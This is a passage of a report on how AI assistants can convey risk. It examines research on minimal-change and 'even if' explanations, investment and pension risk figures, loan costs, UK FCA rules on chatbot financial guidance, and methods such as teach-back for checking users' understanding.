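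The study's definition of a correct decision also deserves caution. Celar and Byrne used only cases with blood alcohol between 0.06% and 0.09%, so every "correct" decision to drive came at a level that is illegal in most of Europe. They also excluded people who strongly opposed driving after even one drink or handling unfamiliar chemicals (49 people in the second experiment). This makes sense for comparing explanations, because these people might have refused in every case, but it leaves out the most careful users.

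The last two experiments reversed all of the app's verdicts and explanations, so that, for example, drinking less put people over the limit. When 186 people made their own decisions, those who had seen the faulty SafeLimit agreed with it 43% of the time, and those who had seen the faulty ChemSafe agreed with it 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. The ChemSafe group also rated the explanations as more helpful than the SafeLimit group did. People could resist bad advice about alcohol because they already knew something about it. They lacked that knowledge about the chemicals, just as many people who ask an assistant about insulin or drug interactions know little about those subjects. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated insulin app in which people tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. Dangerous mistakes are harder to notice when an assistant makes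 them only occasionally and is usually right than when an app is always wrong.

"If" explanations can also persuade people to change their minds. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes experiments that used Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which people choose between a certain result and a gamble. Participants chose, then learned that an AI system recommended the opposite. Only about a fifth to a quarter of those who had made the typical choice switched, compared with about half when a human expert recommended the opposite. When the AI system added that in previous cases the outcome would have been worse under the option they had chosen, between a third and nearly half switched. A matching "because" explanation had little or no effect.

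This is indirect evidence about minimal-change advice, because the explanations referred to past cases and didn't describe a smallest change. The research behind the account was also awaiting publication in July 2026. Both options in the problem save 200 of 600 lives on average, so switching wasn't a mistake. But participants couldn't check the claim about previous cases, and it still changed many of their decisions. A user who can't check an assistant's claim that "one drink fewer would be fine" is in a similar position.

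### Loans and job applications

Fokkema and colleagues prove that minimal-change advice can cause trouble even when everyone follows it and the model is as accurate as the data allow. For example, suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and refuses 100 people who each have a 10% chance. About 10 of them would have repaid, so the bank has made about 10 mistakes and has no defaults from this group.

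The bank now tells each of the 100 applicants the smallest change that would get them a loan. They all make the change, and the bank lends to all of them. In the best case, the change improves their finances and raises each applicant's chance of repaying to 50%, the boundary for getting a loan, so about 50 default. In the worst case, the change affects only what the model measures, not their chance of repaying, and about 90 default. Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this second kind of change with a person who takes cough drops before a COVID-19 symptom check, which changes the result but not the chance of infection.

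The general proof works the same way. An optimal model has less than a 50% chance of being wrong about someone well below the line, and exactly a 50% chance at the line, where it is least certain. Moving people to the line therefore increases the number of mistakes. In one worked example with two overlapping groups, the error rate rises from about 10% to 31% even though everyone's prospects really improve.

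This counts mistakes, not harm to borrowers. In the best case above, 50 people get and repay loans they wouldn't have gotten without the advice. Whether that makes up for 50 defaults depends on what a default does to a family, which the proof doesn't address.

In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, the tests on real data mostly agree with the proof. With census data, the error rate of a simple model rose from 21–22% to 30–35%, depending on how the software searched for the smallest change. Errors also rose in most tests on home-equity loan data, but fell in a few. On a third data set, also about credit, errors may have fallen, but the estimates were too noisy to tell. Nobody had made the suggested changes, so the researchers used another model to estimate who would then repay.

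A bank can protect itself by setting a stricter approval threshold. Fokkema and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the same people then get loans as before, but some must improve their finances first, which should reduce defaults. The people whom the bank would have refused without the advice gain nothing from this. An adviser who cares about the applicant could instead recommend a larger change. If the 100 people in the example had aimed for a 90% chance of repaying, about 10 would default.

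Minimal-change advice can also leave out facts that matter to the person. Upadhyay and colleagues asked participants to act as career counselors for students whose internship applications had failed. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters and had to get the student accepted as quickly as possible, because the student couldn't afford to stay near campus for long. In some tasks they saw the successful combination of skills closest to the student's own, and in others a ranked list of the three most important skills. The algorithm that produced both didn't account for the course timetable or the student's urgency.

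In the first experiment, which analysed 100 participants, acceptance rates were similar with minimal-change advice (78.5%) and with the list (77.2%). When the recommended courses took three semesters but a two-semester plan was possible, about nine in ten successful plans made with minimal-change advice took three semesters, compared with about half of those made with the list. The averages were 2.90 and 2.47 semesters. Most participants followed the recommendation. Even so, 74% said they preferred the minimal-change advice to the list, mainly because it was specific.

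Two minimal-change suggestions worked better than one in some respects. In the third experiment, they raised acceptance to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% for the list. But when neither suggestion fitted the timetable, successful plans still took 2.95 semesters, compared with 2.36 for the list. These results come from volunteers dealing with invented students. A real user's life contains far more that an algorithm doesn't know about. Unlike the software in the experiment, an assistant can ask "Is there anything that would make this hard for you?" and might learn that the user works nights or can't exercise because of a bad knee.

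### "Even if" explanations

A related kind of explanation describes a change that would make no difference. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) gives the example of a customer who is refused a $70,000 loan and told, "Even if you asked for a $10k loan, you would still be refused." This sounds discouraging, but it tells the customer that the size of the loan isn't the main problem.

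An "even if" explanation can correct minimal-change advice. Telling someone who has had five drinks, "Even if you had had one drink fewer, you wouldn't be fit to drive," keeps them from concluding that they could have driven safely after four.

This advice becomes dangerous when the verdict is already favorable. Most of the algorithms look for the largest change that leaves the verdict as it is, so they stop just short of the point where it would become unfavorable. In another example from Aryal and Keane, a customer who has asked for $20,000 learns that he could borrow $65,000, although a request for $70,000 would fail. Aryal and Keane test their algorithm on five datasets, including one on blood alcohol. If an 80 kg man had two drinks in two hours, his level would be about 0.02%, and a search of this kind could produce the message, "Even if you had had four, you would still be under the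 limit."

"Even if" statements can also make a cause seem less important. In a story Byrne describes, a runner loses a race after taking a painkiller that makes her tired. People blamed the painkiller less when they knew that the other one available would also have made her tired. Similarly, a driver who hears that two more drinks would not have changed the verdict may conclude that they would have had little effect on his driving.

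Aryal and Keane propose explaining why the change makes no difference, for example that the customer's credit score is good enough for a larger loan. People in their user studies preferred this fuller version. Their preference is a poor guide to safety, because participants in the internship experiments also preferred the advice that led to slower plans.

### The case for small steps

Small steps are manageable, and when a risk falls gradually, each one helps. The blood pressure trials described earlier in this report found about 10% fewer major cardiovascular events when blood pressure fell by only 5 points. If the 55-year-old can manage only a 5-point drop, an assistant should encourage him to make it. But advice that treats crossing a threshold as the goal is a problem because he may stop as soon as he crosses it.

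*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical defense of recommended actions, using the example of car insurance. An insurer quotes a price, recommends a change, such as fitting a device that records driving, and states the new price if the customer makes the change. The customer goes ahead only if the saving is worth the cost and effort. Since the new price is guaranteed, following the recommendation can't leave the customer worse off than doing nothing. A simplified description of how the insurer sets prices offers no such guarantee, because it may exaggerate the saving and lead the customer to pay for a change that isn't worth the money.

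The theorem is correct, but it defines "harm" narrowly, as a worse balance between the model's verdict and the person's effort. By this definition, a man who waits 75 minutes and gets the verdict "under the limit" has suffered no harm, even if he crashes on the way home. The proof also assumes that people either follow the recommendation exactly or change nothing, but many would probably wait 45 minutes and hope that was enough.

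The most encouraging study of AI coaching tests something broader than minimal-change advice. Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google Research, built a system that uses fitness tracker data to predict how more steps, sleep or exercise would change a person's health measurements over 12 weeks. It ranks the options by predicted benefit and effort required, within safety limits, and a language model turns the results into a plan. For comparison, the same language model wrote plans using the person's tracker history without the predictions.

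Five certified lifestyle coaches compared the plans without knowing which was which. They preferred the prediction-based plans for overall quality in 71.4% of comparisons and expected people to stick to them better in 71.0%. Five doctors judged the limits on exercise intensity safe in 99.2% of ratings of the prediction-based plans and 97.6% of ratings of the comparison plans, so the study gives little reason to think that the predictions made the plans safer. The researchers created all the plans from past data and nobody followed them, so the coaches' expectations about adherence are untested.

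The system also weighs benefit against effort instead of looking for the least effort needed to cross a threshold, so it can recommend a bigger change when the extra benefit is worth the effort. That seems a better model for an assistant than minimal-change advice.

### Rules for an assistant

The advice should include a margin so that it still holds if the uncertain inputs turn out to be unfavorable. Suppose the 55-year-old's estimate of 12 in 100 has a range of 10 to 14, so his true risk could be about 17% higher than the estimate. To be fairly confident that his risk is below 10 in 100, he needs an estimate of about 8.5 rather than 9.9. The assistant should also tell him that his risk doesn't suddenly change at 10 and that going lower still helps.

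An assistant should name the safest option first. Most participants in the internship experiment followed the one recommendation they saw, so the first option an assistant mentions may be the only one a user considers. For a smoker, the safest option is to stop completely. If the user can't or won't do that, the assistant can suggest cutting down as a step towards stopping, and add that smoking one cigarette a day still carries nearly half the extra heart risk of smoking 20.

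Assistants should describe what could hurt someone ("Your reactions are slower than you think") instead of which side of a line they are on ("under the limit" or "low risk"). When the verdict is bad, the assistant should use the "because" form, which led to better decisions in Celar and Byrne's over-the-limit cases. The table shows possible wording.

| User's question | Minimal-change reply | Better reply |
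|---|---|---|
| "I've had five drinks. Can I drive?" | "Wait 75 minutes and you'll be under the limit." | "Don't drive tonight, because five drinks are enough to impair your driving. Alcohol could stay in your blood for another 7 to 11 hours." |
| "How can I lower my heart risk score?" (from someone who smokes 20 a day) | "Smoke 19 a day." | "Stopping completely would help most. Even one a day carries nearly half the extra heart risk of 20." |
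| "How do I get this loan?" | "Ask for $2,000 less." | "Asking for $2,000 less might be enough, but check first that you could still make the payments if your income fell." |

An assistant should not suggest the smallest sufficient change when an error could kill. This covers driving after drinking, doses of insulin and other drugs, and mixing medicines with alcohol. For example, someone who has taken ten 500 mg paracetamol tablets in a day has exceeded the usual adult maximum of eight. It is true that two fewer would have been within the limit, but saying so could make the overdose sound trivial. The assistant should tell the person to call a poison center or a doctor now, even if they feel well.

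The Widmark formula for estimating blood alcohol is public, and a man who gets no answer from the assistant may find a website that does the calculation without any warning. The assistant can therefore discuss his estimate openly, telling him that five drinks in two hours put a man of his size at about 0.10% and that the true figure could be higher. It should not tell him how many minutes he would have to wait to fall just under the limit, because he could use that number tonight only to decide to drive. If he asks before a party how many drinks he can have and still drive home, the assistant should say none and offer to help him arrange a lift.

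## Conveying the risk of investments, pensions and debt

The 55-year-old might next ask a chatbot whether to move £10,000 of his savings into a share fund. In a 2025 survey by the bank Lloyds, 56% of UK adults had used AI for financial advice in the previous year, according to ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation*.

A heart attack either happens or doesn't, so a single probability describes the risk. But an investment can end up worth far less or far more than the user put in, so "a 15 in 100 chance of a loss" could mean losing £50 or £5,000.

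The reference class is also much weaker. QRISK3 draws on millions of patients, but a century of share prices contains only ten separate ten-year periods, and the economy of the earliest ones looked little like today's. Investors also tend to gain or lose together. If the heart estimate is right, about 12 of 100 patients will have a heart attack, but if 100 people buy the same fund on the same day and sell it ten years later, either all of them lose money or none do. An assistant should therefore write "you would lose money in 15 of 100 possible ten-year periods" rather than "of 100 people like you, 15 will lose money".

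The chance of having had a heart attack can only grow as the period gets longer, whereas the chance of an investment loss usually shrinks. But the size of a bad investment loss can grow over longer periods.

### The same £10,000 after one year and after ten

Assume the fund's yearly log return averages 5%, with a standard deviation of 15%. A log return is the natural logarithm of the end value divided by the starting value, so a log return of 5% turns £10,000 into £10,000 × e^0.05 = £10,513. The standard deviation, which the investment industry calls volatility, measures how widely yearly returns spread around their average.

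Log returns have the advantage that they add up from year to year. If the years are independent and the returns follow a bell curve, the total log return after *t* years averages 0.05*t* and has a standard deviation of 0.15√*t*. The investor loses money if the total is below zero:

Chance of a loss = Φ(−0.05*t* ÷ 0.15√*t*) = Φ(−√*t* ÷ 3)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Five in 100 outcomes fall below the worst-in-twenty result, which is £10,000 × e^(0.05*t* − 1.645 × 0.15√*t*).

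| Years held | Chance of a loss | Average loss, if there is one | Worst-in-twenty result | Middle result | Best-in-twenty result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 in 100 | £950 | £8,200 | £10,500 | £13,500 |
| 5 | 23 in 100 | £1,700 | £7,400 | £12,800 | £22,300 |
| 10 | 15 in 100 | £2,000 | £7,600 | £16,500 | £36,000 |
| 20 | 7 in 100 | £2,300 | £9,000 | £27,200 | £81,900 |

"If you hold the fund for ten years instead of one, your chance of a loss falls from 37 in 100 to 15 in 100" is true, but it misleads on its own because it suggests that time makes the investment safer in every way. The worst-in-twenty result is £600 lower after ten years than after one, and the average loss has doubled. That result keeps falling until about the sixth year and stays below £10,000 for about 24 years. The worst-in-twenty figure is also a poor summary by itself, since it hides a middle result of £16,500.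 The assistant needs to give all three:

> If you put £10,000 into this fund for ten years, the middle result is about £16,500. In about 15 of 100 possible ten-year periods you would end up with less than £10,000, and in 5 of 100 with less than £7,600. If you took the money out after one year, the chance of a loss would be about 37 in 100. These figures assume that the fund grows by about 5% in a typical year. Prices will rise too, so £10,000 will buy less in ten years than it does now.

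The last two sentences matter more than they would in a medical answer. Even 100 years of returns with a standard deviation of 15% would give an estimate of the average only to within about 3 percentage points (1.96 × 15 ÷ √100). If the true average is 2%, the chance of a loss after ten years is 34 in 100, and if it is 8%, the chance is 5 in 100. Real markets also crash more often than a bell curve predicts. With inflation of 2% a year, the chance that the investment buys less after ten years than £10,000 buys today is 26 in 100 rather than 15 in 100.

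Leaving the money where it is also has a risk. If its account pays 1% a year while prices rise by 2%, the money will buy about 9% less after ten years. The assistant should show this loss beside the fund's figures as the baseline for the decision.

### How people respond to different formats

Investment documents often give volatility alone, but most people can't tell from "15% volatility" what could happen to their money. The assistant can explain that, for the fund above, this volatility means the investor would lose more than 9.5% in about 16 of 100 years.

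A chart of the range of returns can mislead even if every number on it is correct. For example, a chart of yearly growth rates might show that nine in ten outcomes lie between −18% and +35% over one year, while average yearly growth over ten years lies between −3% and +14%. The range looks much narrower over ten years, but in pounds it is much wider. An investment of £10,000 would be worth £8,200–£13,500 after one year and £7,600–£36,000 after ten. The chart should show pounds, because they are what the investor will have to spend.

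Many experiments have found that people take more investment risk after seeing long-run returns than after seeing one-year returns, which makes sense because losses are rarer over long periods. Researchers reported similar effects from showing returns less often, or for the whole portfolio instead of each investment. In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011) tested all three changes with participants who invested in real mutual funds over a year. None of the changes raised the share people invested in equities. In the 2016 version of the paper, Beshears and colleagues conclude that the earlier effects disappear when the investment setting is more realistic.

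The FINRA Foundation's *Can Psychological Aggregation Manipulations Affect Portfolio Risk Taking?* found that people who saw a graph of past returns put more into equities than people who saw none, whichever graph they saw. The foundation suggests, plausibly, that investors may not know how well equities have done in the past. Since a graph of past returns can affect how people invest, an assistant that draws one should show the bad outcomes as clearly as the good ones.

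Other researchers have let people experience risk through simulation as well as read about it. In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) had participants choose twice among financial products with different levels of capital protection. Before the first choice, participants read a description of the possible returns, sometimes with a graph. Before the second, they also used a simulator to draw random returns from the same distribution, which gave them the same information in another form. They then understood the risks considerably better, chose riskier products and didn't regret it. Whether the riskier choices were better depends on what each person could afford to lose, which a laboratory experiment can't determine.

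The reported benefits of simulated experience have not held up well. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2017), in *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?*, concluded that simulations seem to change how risky an investment feels in the short term but not how people invest over longer periods. *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?* describes an attempt to reproduce the benefits in four online studies with 3,804 participants, some with investment experience. In some settings, the returns people sampled were a poor guide to future returns, as past share prices often are. Neither the simulator nor the other formats tested produced the gains reported in earlier work.

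Lejarraga and colleagues also warn that people who have both a description and their own samples often choose as if they had never seen the description. This is a problem because small samples often miss rare events. If an assistant simulated the ten-year investment and the user drew ten results, there would be about a 20% chance that none showed a loss, and a 60% chance that none was as bad as the worst-in-twenty result. A user who then trusted the draws over the description would be worse informed than before. The table of amounts is safer, and anyone who wants a simulation should see hundreds of results at once.

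### Whether a pension will last

Financial planners usually test a retirement plan with a Monte Carlo simulation. Software generates, say, 1,000 random sequences of investment returns and counts how many leave the retiree with money at the end of the plan. If 800 do, the plan has an "80% probability of success".

A retirement plan's probability of success has the same fault as the chance of a loss, because it doesn't show how bad the bad outcomes are. Suppose two people each want to spend £2,000 a month and each have a plan with an 80% probability of success. One has guaranteed pensions of £1,800 a month and the other £400 a month. If their savings run out, the first has to cut spending by a tenth and the second by four-fifths. The probability also doesn't distinguish between running out of savings at 75 and at 93.

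*To change your clients' view of retirement, stop using this phrase* (ThinkAdvisor, 2025) reports a 2025 conference session in which the planning experts Michael Kitces and Michael Finke warned that the same plan can feel very different to clients depending on how the adviser frames it. They said advisers shouldn't present a plan's percentage chance of success without explaining what success and failure mean. Some planners prefer to talk about the chance of having to adjust, since most retirees would cut their spending long before the money ran out. This advice comes from professional experience, not trials, but it is easy to follow. The assistant could write, "In about 80 of 100 simulated futures, your savings last until you are 95. In the other 20, you would need to live on £1,800 a month instead of £2,000."

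How long the money must last depends on how long the person lives, and people's guesses about that change with the wording of the question. *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, by Payne, Sagara and colleagues, reports experiments in which one group gave their chances of living to a certain age and the other gave their chances of dying by it. A 45% chance of living to 85 is the same as a 55% chance of dying by 85. But across three studies with 2,300 respondents, the answers of the "live to" group implied a life expectancy 7.4 to 9.2 years longer. The Russell Sage Foundation, which funded the work, notes that the gap appeared at every age from 55 to 95. Unlike most of the investment findings, this one has been replicated, in samples of 2,000 people each in the Netherlands and Australia. But the studies asked about a series of ages, so a single question might produce a different gap.

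The wording also affected people's preference for annuities, contracts that pay an income until death. An assistant that asks "How long do you expect to live?" and plans around the answer would carry this bias into the plan. It should instead take the survival odds from published life tables and state the chances of both living to a given age and dying before it, for example, "Of 100 men your age, about 45 live to 85 and about 55 die before then" (the numbers are illustrative). The wording can still affect how people feel about those odds, but it can't shift the life expectancy used in the plan by eight years.

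Giving users only a life expectancy is risky, because it is an average and around half of people outlive it. Mitchell, Hurwitz and Sade (2022) randomly assigned people to read short scenarios about either life expectancy or longevity, the prospect of living to an old age. The longevity scenarios changed both people's financial decisions and their beliefs about their own survival, while the life expectancy scenarios changed only their choices about annuities. Merely prompting people to think about financial decisions also changed their beliefs about survival, so even a neutral question from an assistant may have some effect.

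Smaller choices of wording matter too. *Temporal Frames of Life Expectancy* (Faro, Tetik and colleagues, 2025) found that "34 more years" feels shorter than "until the age of 84". J-PAL's *Why Don't People Insure Late Life Consumption in the United States?* found in an experiment that people were more likely to prefer an annuity when the options emphasized what they could spend in future. An assistant can avoid leaning either way by saying both what an annuity would pay each month for life and what the person's family would lose if he died early.

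Government pension websites in the UK and the US already tell people to consider how long their money needs to last and offer life expectancy calculators. Robinson and Comerford point out in *The Effect on Annuities Preference of Prompts to Consider Life Expectancy* that theories conflict on whether following this advice makes annuities more or less attractive. The reason to give people survival odds is therefore that they need them to plan, not that the odds lead to a particular choice.

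### What a loan costs and what could go wrong

With a fixed-rate loan, the cost is certain if the borrower makes every payment, but the monthly figure hides most of it. Suppose the 55-year-old borrows £5,000 at an annual percentage rate (APR) of 10%:

| Length of loan | Monthly payment | Total interest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | £160 | £772 |
| 5 years | £105 | £1,311 |

Describing the longer loan as "only £105 a month" is misleading, much like saying "only a 15 in 100 chance of a loss", because it leaves out the extra £539 the loan costs overall. An assistant should give the monthly payment and the total in pounds together, since few people can work out either figure from an APR.

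The borrower's other risk is default, which usually means missing several payments. Lenders estimate this risk from the records of earlier borrowers but seldom tell the applicant the result. Suppose 4 in 100 borrowers like him default each year. If that rate stays constant, his chance of default is about 12 in 100 over three years and about 18 in 100 over five. The chance of default therefore grows with time, unlike the chance of an investment loss, which shrinks. However, the smaller payments on the longer loan would make default somewhat less likely in each year.

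An assistant will rarely have a sound estimate of a borrower's chance of default, and it shouldn't invent one from a credit score. It can instead calculate what would put the borrower in difficulty. On a £200,000 mortgage over 25 years, a rise in the interest rate from 4% to 6% lifts the monthly payment from about £1,056 to £1,289. Nobody can give a reliable probability that rates will rise that far, but the borrower can judge whether he could find another £233 a month. This check also protects an applicant who has trimmed a loan request just enough to win approval and has no spare money in his budget.

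### Risk scores on official documents

Regulators have long tried to solve these problems by prescribing a standard format. European rules require the short documents that investors receive before they buy to show a risk indicator from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest). The rules for packaged products (PRIIPs) and the older rules for ordinary funds (UCITS) calculate this score differently. The fund in the example, with a volatility of 15%, gets a 4 under PRIIPs but is on the border between 5 and 6 under UCITS.

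The UK is replacing both. *Supporting informed decision making* (2025), from the country's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets out the final rules for funds and similar products, which about 12.5 million UK adults hold. Companies could switch to the new format from April 2026 and must do so by 8 June 2027. A score from 1 to 10 replaces the old indicator, and it depends mainly on volatility:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
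|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility (%) | under 0.5 | 0.5–2 | 2–5 | 5–9 | 9–12 | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–30 | 30–50 | 50 or more |

The example fund scores 6. Some firms objected that funds tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, could also get a 6, which might put off new investors. The FCA kept the bands, arguing that even "safer" products carry risks that people should know about.

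There is little evidence that people interpret such scores well. The FCA says its own tests showed slightly better comprehension with the 10-point scale, and that people are more used to scores out of 10. It also says that consumers don't usually read the existing documents, and that most participants in its tests didn't find them engaging. The new rules therefore leave the design to companies and prescribe only the key figures, so that people can compare products.

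A score works like a verbal label, even though it is a number. The middle of the band for a 6 is four times as volatile as the middle of the band for a 3, though a 6 looks only twice as risky. The score is the same for someone who needs the money next year and someone who will leave it for 20 years, and it doesn't give the chance or size of a loss. The FCA calls it a "risk and return" score to encourage a balanced picture, but a higher score doesn't guarantee a higher return. For example, a company must add at least 1 if a fund's assets are hard to sell, unless the fund already scores 9 or trades regularly on an exchange. Any product that can lose more than the investor put in gets a 10.

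Because of these adjustments, an assistant can't reliably infer a product's volatility from its score. It should look up the volatility and use the score only to compare products under the same rules. It should also state the scale, as in "6 out of 10", because a user who remembers the old scale could mistake a 6 for the second-highest level.

The new document must also include a line graph of what £10,000 invested in the product would have been worth over the past ten years, with a warning that this may not represent longer-term performance. Sellers may replace the £10,000 with the amount the person plans to invest, which is a useful form of personalisation. But the graph shows a single ten-year period, and under the assumptions above 85 of every 100 such periods end in a gain, so most investors in the example fund would see a rising line and no sign of the £7,600 result. An assistant can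 give the range of outcomes beside the graph. The new regime excludes pension products, so users won't have this document for them.

### How the UK rules treat AI guidance

These requirements apply to the firms that make and sell investments. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, although a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it. So a chatbot that recommends a fund apparently doesn't have to give the buyer the score and the graph that the fund company must provide.

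*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA commissioned, questions whether this boundary still works. It notes that conversations with tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often resemble advice, and that the problem extends to pensions, mortgages and debt. Under the "targeted support" regime, which came into force in April 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *FCA perimeter report 2026 key takeaways*, 2026), authorised firms may recommend products to groups of people with shared characteristics, yet a chatbot can tailor its answer to one person's salary, debts and plans without any authorisation. Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose models within three to six months, and then either change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary or leave the boundary where it is.

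Some lawyers think existing law already covers more than the FCA admits. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), the solicitor Gareth Fatchett argues that the FCA's view that chatbot users aren't receiving regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny", though he accepts that there are legal complications. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not press for new legislation. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that offer AI agents for financial services.

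Many users don't know which protections apply to financial information from AI. EconoTimes describes a July 2026 FCA survey of 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that rules cover AI-generated financial information. In a separate survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to redress if a general-purpose chatbot gave them investment advice. Mills reports that about 26% of people trust such tools for financial advice.

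The FCA's remedy is to ask AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", though it set no deadline (Rusu, 2026, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech by its chief data officer; quoted in Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). A general disclaimer may not be enough, since detailed warnings in the health chatbot experiment described earlier lowered people's trust in AI without making them surer when to rely on it. A more useful warning would appear next to the figures and be specific to the decision, such as "If you invest on the basis of this answer and lose money, you can't claim compensation for bad advice".

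## Checking understanding and what people then do

Suppose the assistant tells the 55-year-old that a drug would lower his risk from 12 in 100 to 9 in 100, and he replies "OK, thanks." He may have understood, or he may think the drug prevents 9 heart attacks in 100. Doctors face the same problem when they ask "Does that make sense?" and the patient nods. Coleman (2026), a family physician, argues in the lecture *Does that make sense?* that relying on patients' own reports of understanding undermines quality and safety.

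In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants understood, but most did so by asking whether they had any questions. Someone who has missed the main point may not know what to ask. *Understanding Informed Consent* found that how well people in Romania thought they understood a consent procedure differed from how well they did on a test.

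### Three ways to check

In teach-back, a clinician asks patients to explain in their own words what they need to know or do. The *Guide to Improving Patient Safety in Primary Care Settings*, from the US government health agency AHRQ, stresses that this means more than repeating what they heard. If the answer is wrong, the clinician explains again and asks again. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends first telling patients that the aim is to communicate well, so that they don't feel tested.

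The systematic review *Teach-back* covers 20 studies, 19 of which reported a benefit on their main outcome. In one emergency department, patients recalled 82% of their discharge instructions with teach-back and 70% without it. But the reviewers rated only four studies as strong, and most of the 20 measured the outcome immediately. In a diabetes study, teach-back improved recall at first, but the advantage had disappeared two weeks later.

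Newer reviews of teach-back draw more cautious conclusions. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, describe a recent meta-analysis of adult patients and their carers that found no consistent gain in knowledge. It found improvements in confidence and in following health advice, but with low or very low certainty. Their own review covers nine trials with 1,299 participants, and the clearest benefit was that caregivers measured children's medicine more accurately. Most of these trials combined teach-back with other help, such as pictograms and dosing syringes. One trial isolated the effect of teach-back by adding it to a visual lesson on how much toothpaste to use, and found no significant difference.

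Participants in these studies mostly learned practical instructions, so the results are indirect evidence about using teach-back to explain probabilities. Even if teach-back doesn't improve learning by itself, it can reveal a failed explanation that a polite "OK, thanks" would hide.

A short comprehension question is quicker to answer. "What was your risk?" is a poor one, because the user can scroll up and copy the number. A better question makes him use it:

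> I want to check that I explained this clearly. If 100 people like you took the drug for 10 years, about how many would avoid a heart attack because of it? Is it 3, 9 or 25?

The answer is 3. Someone who picks 9 has confused the people the drug helps with those who have a heart attack despite taking it. Someone who picks 25 has read the 25% relative reduction as a count, as many dentists did in the trial described earlier. One user in three would be right by guessing, so an open question is a better test of understanding when the decision is serious.

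Offering a second format can help correct a misunderstanding, so it is most useful after a user answers a comprehension question wrongly. It doesn't show whether the user has understood, because someone who likes a picture may still misread it. Nguyen cites research in which adding icon arrays to numbers substantially improved comprehension, even among people with very weak number skills.

All three can work in a chat. Open questions suit spoken conversations, and multiple-choice questions suit text. The closest evidence on remote conversations is a review, *Teach Back Techniques in Telehealth*, which associates teach-back with better knowledge and confidence but notes small samples and short follow-up. According to *DischargeSim* (2025), a benchmark of conversations with patients leaving hospital, developers have rarely built teach-back into language models or tested it there.

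Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, trained a small model to discuss hospital discharge notes with patients. In the second stage of training, they rewarded the model according to how well a simulated patient then did on a comprehension test, and its messages became shorter and easier to read. In a trial with 13 students playing patients, average scores were 65% after a chat with a non-expert, 72% with the model and 75% with an expert. With only four or five students in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

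An assistant should probably check that the user understands a risk estimate when a decision depends on it, and skip the check when the user is only curious. Nobody seems to have measured how many checks users will tolerate before leaving the conversation.

### Numeracy, and whether to adapt the format

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers. Researchers measure it with objective tests or subjective scales. Objective tests use short problems, such as how many of 1,000 people will get a disease if each has a 1% chance (10), or whether 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 is the biggest risk. On subjective scales, people rate how good they are with fractions or percentages. People find the scales less annoying, but they can misjudge their own numeracy, just as they can say "yes, I understand" when they don't.

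Numeracy can affect decisions as well as test scores. Nguyen describes an international survey that asked postmenopausal women how high their fracture risk would have to be before they accepted a drug. The median answer was 10% among women with stronger number skills and 5% among those with weaker skills. The survey can't show whether the less numerate women felt that 5% was a large risk or differed in other ways, such as how much they trusted medicines.

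The evidence gives an assistant little reason to judge a user's numeracy and choose a format to match. In the experiments on icon arrays and natural frequencies described earlier, the format mattered mainly to people with strong number skills. Neither study found a format that helped one group and harmed the other, so one good format would have served both.

Tailoring has risks too. *ReLay* (2026), which tested health summaries personalised by language models on 50 lay readers, warns that such models may reinforce users' biases or produce uneven quality across demographic groups. An assistant that inferred weak number skills from someone's spelling might replace "12 in 100" with "a moderate risk" and leave them less well informed. It is safer to adapt vocabulary, length and language while keeping the numbers the same, and to change the format only after a check shows that the user did not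 understand the first one.

### What decision aids achieve

Decision aids set out the options and help people work out what matters to them. Cochrane's latest review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions, about twice as many trials as the previous version. It compares decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

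| Outcome | Result with a decision aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 | High |
| Informed choice that matches the person's values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 | Moderate |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

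The ratios need a baseline, like any relative figure. If 30 in 100 people had an accurate idea of the risks under usual care, about 58 would have one with a decision aid. The other 42 or so would not, which is another reason to check understanding.

These results may not carry over to chatbots. Experts write a decision aid and can review every sentence before anyone sees it, whereas an assistant composes its answer on the spot. An assistant that gives a single estimate also leaves out most of what a decision aid contains. To be more like a decision aid, its answer would have to cover every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and ask what the user cares about.

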